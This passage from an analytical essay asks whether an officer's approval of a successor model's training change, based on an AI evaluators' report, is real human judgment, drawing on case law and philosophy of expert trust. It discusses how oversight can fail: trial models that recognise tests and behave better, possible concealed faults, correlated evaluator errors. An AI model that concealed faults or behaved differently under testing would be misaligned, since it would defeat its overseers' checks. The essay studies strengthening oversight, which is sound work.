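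| *Van Gorkom* (1985) and section 141(e) | Did the directors inform themselves and rely on a competent, carefully chosen adviser? | Unclear, because she read a full report but questioned nobody | An expert who had tested the evaluators took her questions |
| *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) | Can the other side question whoever did the work? | Fails | People who had graded the transcripts answered a critic's questions |
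| *Daubert* (1993) | Has anyone tested the method and measured its errors? | Fails | The evaluators had caught nearly all of 300 transcripts known to be dangerous |
| California's insurance law (2024) | Did a qualified person consider the individual case? | Probably fails, because she saw none of the underlying record | She read the transcripts behind the main findings |
| Wheeler's compiler check (2009) | Does an unrelated checker confirm the result? | Fails | Another developer's evaluators and a sample read by people gave the same result |

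She passes five of the fourteen and fails seven, and the other two depend on facts the example leaves open.

None of these rules requires the signer to redo the work. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court let Wallace's staff sift the evidence for him, and Delaware law lets directors rely on a valuer. But in nearly all the court cases, people had done the underlying work. Bureau officials drafted Wallace's findings, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote most of Justice Groves's judgment, and Elizabeth Rast tested the drugs. Even if the signer had barely looked, somebody had examined the evidence and could, in principle, explain it. Nobody has done that for the officer, so the lenient cases support her less than they appear to in the table.

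### Why the rules disagree

*Carltona* and *Consumers' Research* are mostly about whose decision it was, so they apply something like the authority test. The 1936 *Morgan* decision, *Cojocaru*, *Pintarich*, the Colombian and Quebec rulings and California's law are closer to the own-consideration test. *Van Gorkom*, *Daubert* and Wheeler's method are about when reliance is justified. *Smith v. Arizona* goes further by requiring a chance to question whoever did the work. The judges in the SCHUFA case avoided the problem by treating the score as the decision.

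The rules that require considering the substance also differ. Reading the report would probably satisfy the 1936 *Morgan* decision, but the Quebec and Colombian rulings and California's law seem to require the approver to consider some evidence or reasoning that did not come from the machine.

The consequences of a mistake by the signer are part of the explanation, as with Groves's judgment and the Quebec award. Judges and legislators have tended to ask for more care before a decision when people have fewer chances to correct a mistake afterwards. *Carltona* fits this pattern badly, since the company lost its factory and had little recourse, though the judges were deciding in wartime. A change to a successor's training may be hard to undo, so it probably belongs with the stricter cases.

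### The case that her approval is human

The officer can reasonably answer that almost everyone relies on work they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig observed that he believed smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, though he had no evidence of his own for either. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, for instance that she has done the necessary research, and are not evidence for the claim itself.

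Hardwig thought this held even if the layperson could not do the research, assess it or understand it. He argued that people who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. He concluded that on questions where experts exist, a rational layperson should usually not make up his own mind.

His best example was a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and one group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

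Few people would deny that those 99 authors exercised human judgment. The officer also signed at the end of a process too large for one person to check, and reading the report may have been the best use of her two hours. This comparison is a strong argument against the view that she had to read all the transcripts herself.

But Hardwig wrote that a chain of people who rely on one another "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The physicists' chain ended with people who had looked at the pictures, whereas hers ends with AI evaluators. Hardwig also suggested that perhaps only the group, and no single physicist, knew the result. By that reasoning, a company could reach a judgment that no employee could reach alone. But if only the group's AI systems have examined the evidence, the human part of the judgment is very small.

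Hardwig also accepted that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He thought these objections mattered more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument for themselves. The officer can't test the evaluators' verdicts, so it matters a great deal to her that the same developer made both the evaluators and the system that proposed the change.

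A more recent account asks for less deference. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that the output of a reliable AI system should replace a user's own reasons. The main argument for it is that if the system is more accurate than the user, adding her own reasons will only make the answer worse. Lange rejects this view, partly because users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. He thinks the output should count as one reason among others, and that a user should hold back from deferring if:

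- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer. The officer knows of no errors, disagreement or further evidence, but only because nobody has looked for them. The first condition is a better guide for her, because nobody has validated these evaluators in any area.

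### How AI evaluators differ from instruments

A nurse records a temperature without knowing how the thermometer works, and an engineer signs a bridge design after testing it with software whose code she has never read. If these count as human judgments, the officer might fairly ask why her approval does not.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why people can rely on ordinary instruments. Some work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas sets off an electrical charge whenever the conditions are right. People don't need to understand the process to rely on it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could fully explain how the lenses worked. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, have no direct physical link to what they describe, but programmers know the procedure and mathematics behind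 them.

Duede argues that deep-learning models, the kind of AI behind today's evaluators, fit neither description. A model's verdict comes from a function produced by training, and nobody can state the general rules it follows or say when they will stop working. Good test scores give only limited assurance, because models that do equally well on the same tests can behave very differently in use. Duede also distinguishes these models from human experts, whose reasons colleagues can examine.

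He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on new grounds, such as experiments on the models themselves. His argument predates AI evaluators that write out a reason for every verdict. A reviewer can check those reasons against the transcript, though Anthropic's experience with the break-ins suggests they may not explain what produced the verdict.

Other philosophers disagree about the categories. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system could be both an instrument and something like an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* holds that AI systems lack the understanding expertise requires, but that a person and a system can together form an expert if she successfully makes it part of her own thinking. An analyst who had spent months testing the evaluators might meet that description. The officer has spent two hours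 with the evaluators' report and has not worked with the evaluators themselves.

The comparison with instruments has another weakness. A trial model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, whereas a nurse does not lower a patient's temperature by measuring it.

People who sign off based on software they cannot check are usually also relying on someone who did check it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of aviation, which has a formal process for qualifying the tools engineers use to produce aircraft software. Its strictness depends partly on how much the tool could affect the finished software. An engineer who relies on a qualified tool has not inspected it herself, but she knows that other people have and what standard they applied. The officer's company has done nothing similar with its evaluators.

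### Goldman's five grounds for trusting an expert

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig's account made a layperson's trust in experts look blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree. The officer has only one report, so she has nothing to compare it with unless the company commissions another.

**Arguments.** A layperson who can't judge a technical claim can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman considered this a fair sign of expertise. He was more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Current AI systems reply smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so a debate between two evaluators would help the officer only if she tracked which objections went unanswered.

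**Agreement from other experts.** Goldman compared agreement among experts to agreement between a guru and followers who believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right.

He showed this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an evaluator passes 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones. A pass is then three times as likely if the model is safe, so an officer who started at 50 percent confidence should move to 75 percent. A second evaluator changes her odds by this factor:

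*chance that it passes a safe model the first one passed ÷ chance that it passes a dangerous model the first one passed*

If the second evaluator has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the factor is again three, and her confidence rises to 90 percent. If it copies the first, the factor is one and she stays at 75 percent. Goldman pointed out that the factor is also one if the second evaluator only sometimes follows the first, as long as it is equally likely to do so whether the first is right or wrong. If it follows the first 95 percent of the time when the first is right and 85 percent when the first is wrong, the factor is about 1.12 and her confidence rises only to 77 percent. The officer does not know the factor for her evaluators, but since they come from one developer, it could easily be close to one.

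**Assessments by other experts.** These include qualifications, but no profession licenses AI evaluators the way medicine licenses doctors. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one possible replacement, in which AI judges apply a written standard based on specialists' reasoning. In a test on news reporting, judges calibrated this way matched the experts' consensus on source quality and the neutrality of answers, and did much better than uncalibrated ones. This is promising for questions on which experts agree. It would help the officer less in deciding whether the trial model concealed something, because there may be few experts on that question and little consensus among them.

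**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites research finding that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The company that trained an AI evaluator and set its instructions may profit if the change passes, even though the evaluator itself earns no salary. The officer already has evidence of this interest, and it counts against the report.

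Goldman thought an expert's **track record** might be a layperson's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Mechanics and doctors build a record in the same way when the car starts or the patient recovers.

Some of an AI evaluator's verdicts will be tested like this, for instance if it passes a model that later attacks a real company's computers. To check its verdicts on concealment, the company would mostly have to rely on planted faults. Goldman also thought it reasonable to extend some trust from proven experts to the people they train. Companies should be more careful about crediting an evaluator's next version with the old one's record because, as Duede warns, models that look equally good in tests can behave differently in use.

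On the day, then, the officer can use only one of Goldman's five grounds, and it is a reason for doubt.

### What the legal cases take for granted

The legal rules on reliance developed around human advisers and witnesses. A client could sue them, a lawyer could question them, and they usually had a track record. Their mistakes also had no connection with what they were judging. Rast might have mixed up two drug samples, but the mistake would not have come from anything she shared with the drugs. AI evaluators may lack all four features, although a company, its regulator and the courts can provide substitutes for most of them.

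Liability is probably the easiest to replace. The company could name someone who vouches for the evaluators and answers for careless testing, and the law could hold the company liable for harm even if the tests looked good.

A critic could test the evaluators with planted faults instead of cross-examination. This has one advantage over questioning a person. Hardwig pointed out that when a layperson challenges an expert, the expert usually ends up deciding whether the objection is good. But missing a planted fault is a failure, however the evaluator explains it. The critic would still need to know the field well enough to choose the right faults.

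Those tests and human-graded transcripts would also provide a track record. Grading 300 transcripts at fifteen minutes each takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. This grading would improve the officer's grounds for approval much more than increasing her reading time from two hours to four.

Independent errors are the hardest to replace, because even AI evaluators from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Fixed rules would help with only some of the questions, and human readers with only a fraction of the transcripts.

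Even a well-tested evaluator can answer the wrong question or work from incomplete evidence. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which compares something with a criterion, from judgement, which determines which grounds matter, and authorisation, which decides whether those grounds are good enough to act on. (Jev is an AI model that its developer sells for fast, structured decisions.) An evaluator can confirm that a proposal meets a rubric without showing that the rubric covers everything important. If it works from a summary that omits a warning, it cannot recover that warning. In the officer's case, AI systems did the evaluation and she gave the authorisation, but it is unclear whether anybody decided which grounds mattered.

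Tan demonstrates one way to make people decide this. In his test project, an AI system wrote a program to design part of an aircraft wing. The program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked acceptable. But Tan had specified in advance what evidence would show that the stress calculation was accurate enough, and some of the criteria lacked sufficient evidence. The workflow referred those criteria to an engineer instead of counting them as passed. The officer's company could likewise decide before testing what evidence each claim in the report needs, and refer any claim without that evidence to a person, however good the score.

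### Three purposes of approval

Whether her approval is good enough also depends on its purpose. A rule that requires human approval might be meant to establish who is responsible, catch errors, or keep people able to refuse.

Her signature serves the first purpose fairly well. She had the power to decide, everyone knows she used it, and the company can ask her why and dismiss her if her reasons are bad. *Carltona* protects this kind of accountability. But it may not be entirely fair to her. Hill warns that formal accountability gives little assurance if the accountable person cannot see the important evidence or intervene effectively, and he cites research on how blame can shift from automated systems onto their human operators. If the trial model hid a fault that never reached the report, the officer would take the blame even though she had no realistic chance of finding it.

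The approval does much less to catch errors. Like Longoni with Rast's notes, she can find only the faults that left some sign in the report. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". The rules in *Daubert* and *Smith v. Arizona* exist largely to catch errors, so her approval fares much worse under them than under *Carltona*.

Formally, she can also refuse. But people usually need a reason to refuse, and apart from her general doubt about where the report came from, all she knows about the change comes from a document that recommends it. She faces the same imbalance as the judge in *Raddatz*, but she has no time left to look for a specific objection and nobody to ask.

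A single approval cannot show whether people are keeping the ability to refuse. If AI systems design and test every successor, the company's staff may forget how to do either. Lange counts this loss of expertise among the dangers of deferring to AI, and thinks people are more likely to stay engaged if they treat AI output as one reason among several. After ten approvals like this one, the company might still have an officer with the authority to refuse, but nobody able to train the next model without the AI system's help. Refusing would then mean stopping work, which few companies would let her do. If the company kept its previous training method working, with staff who could run it, she could refuse without having to prove that the new method was dangerous.
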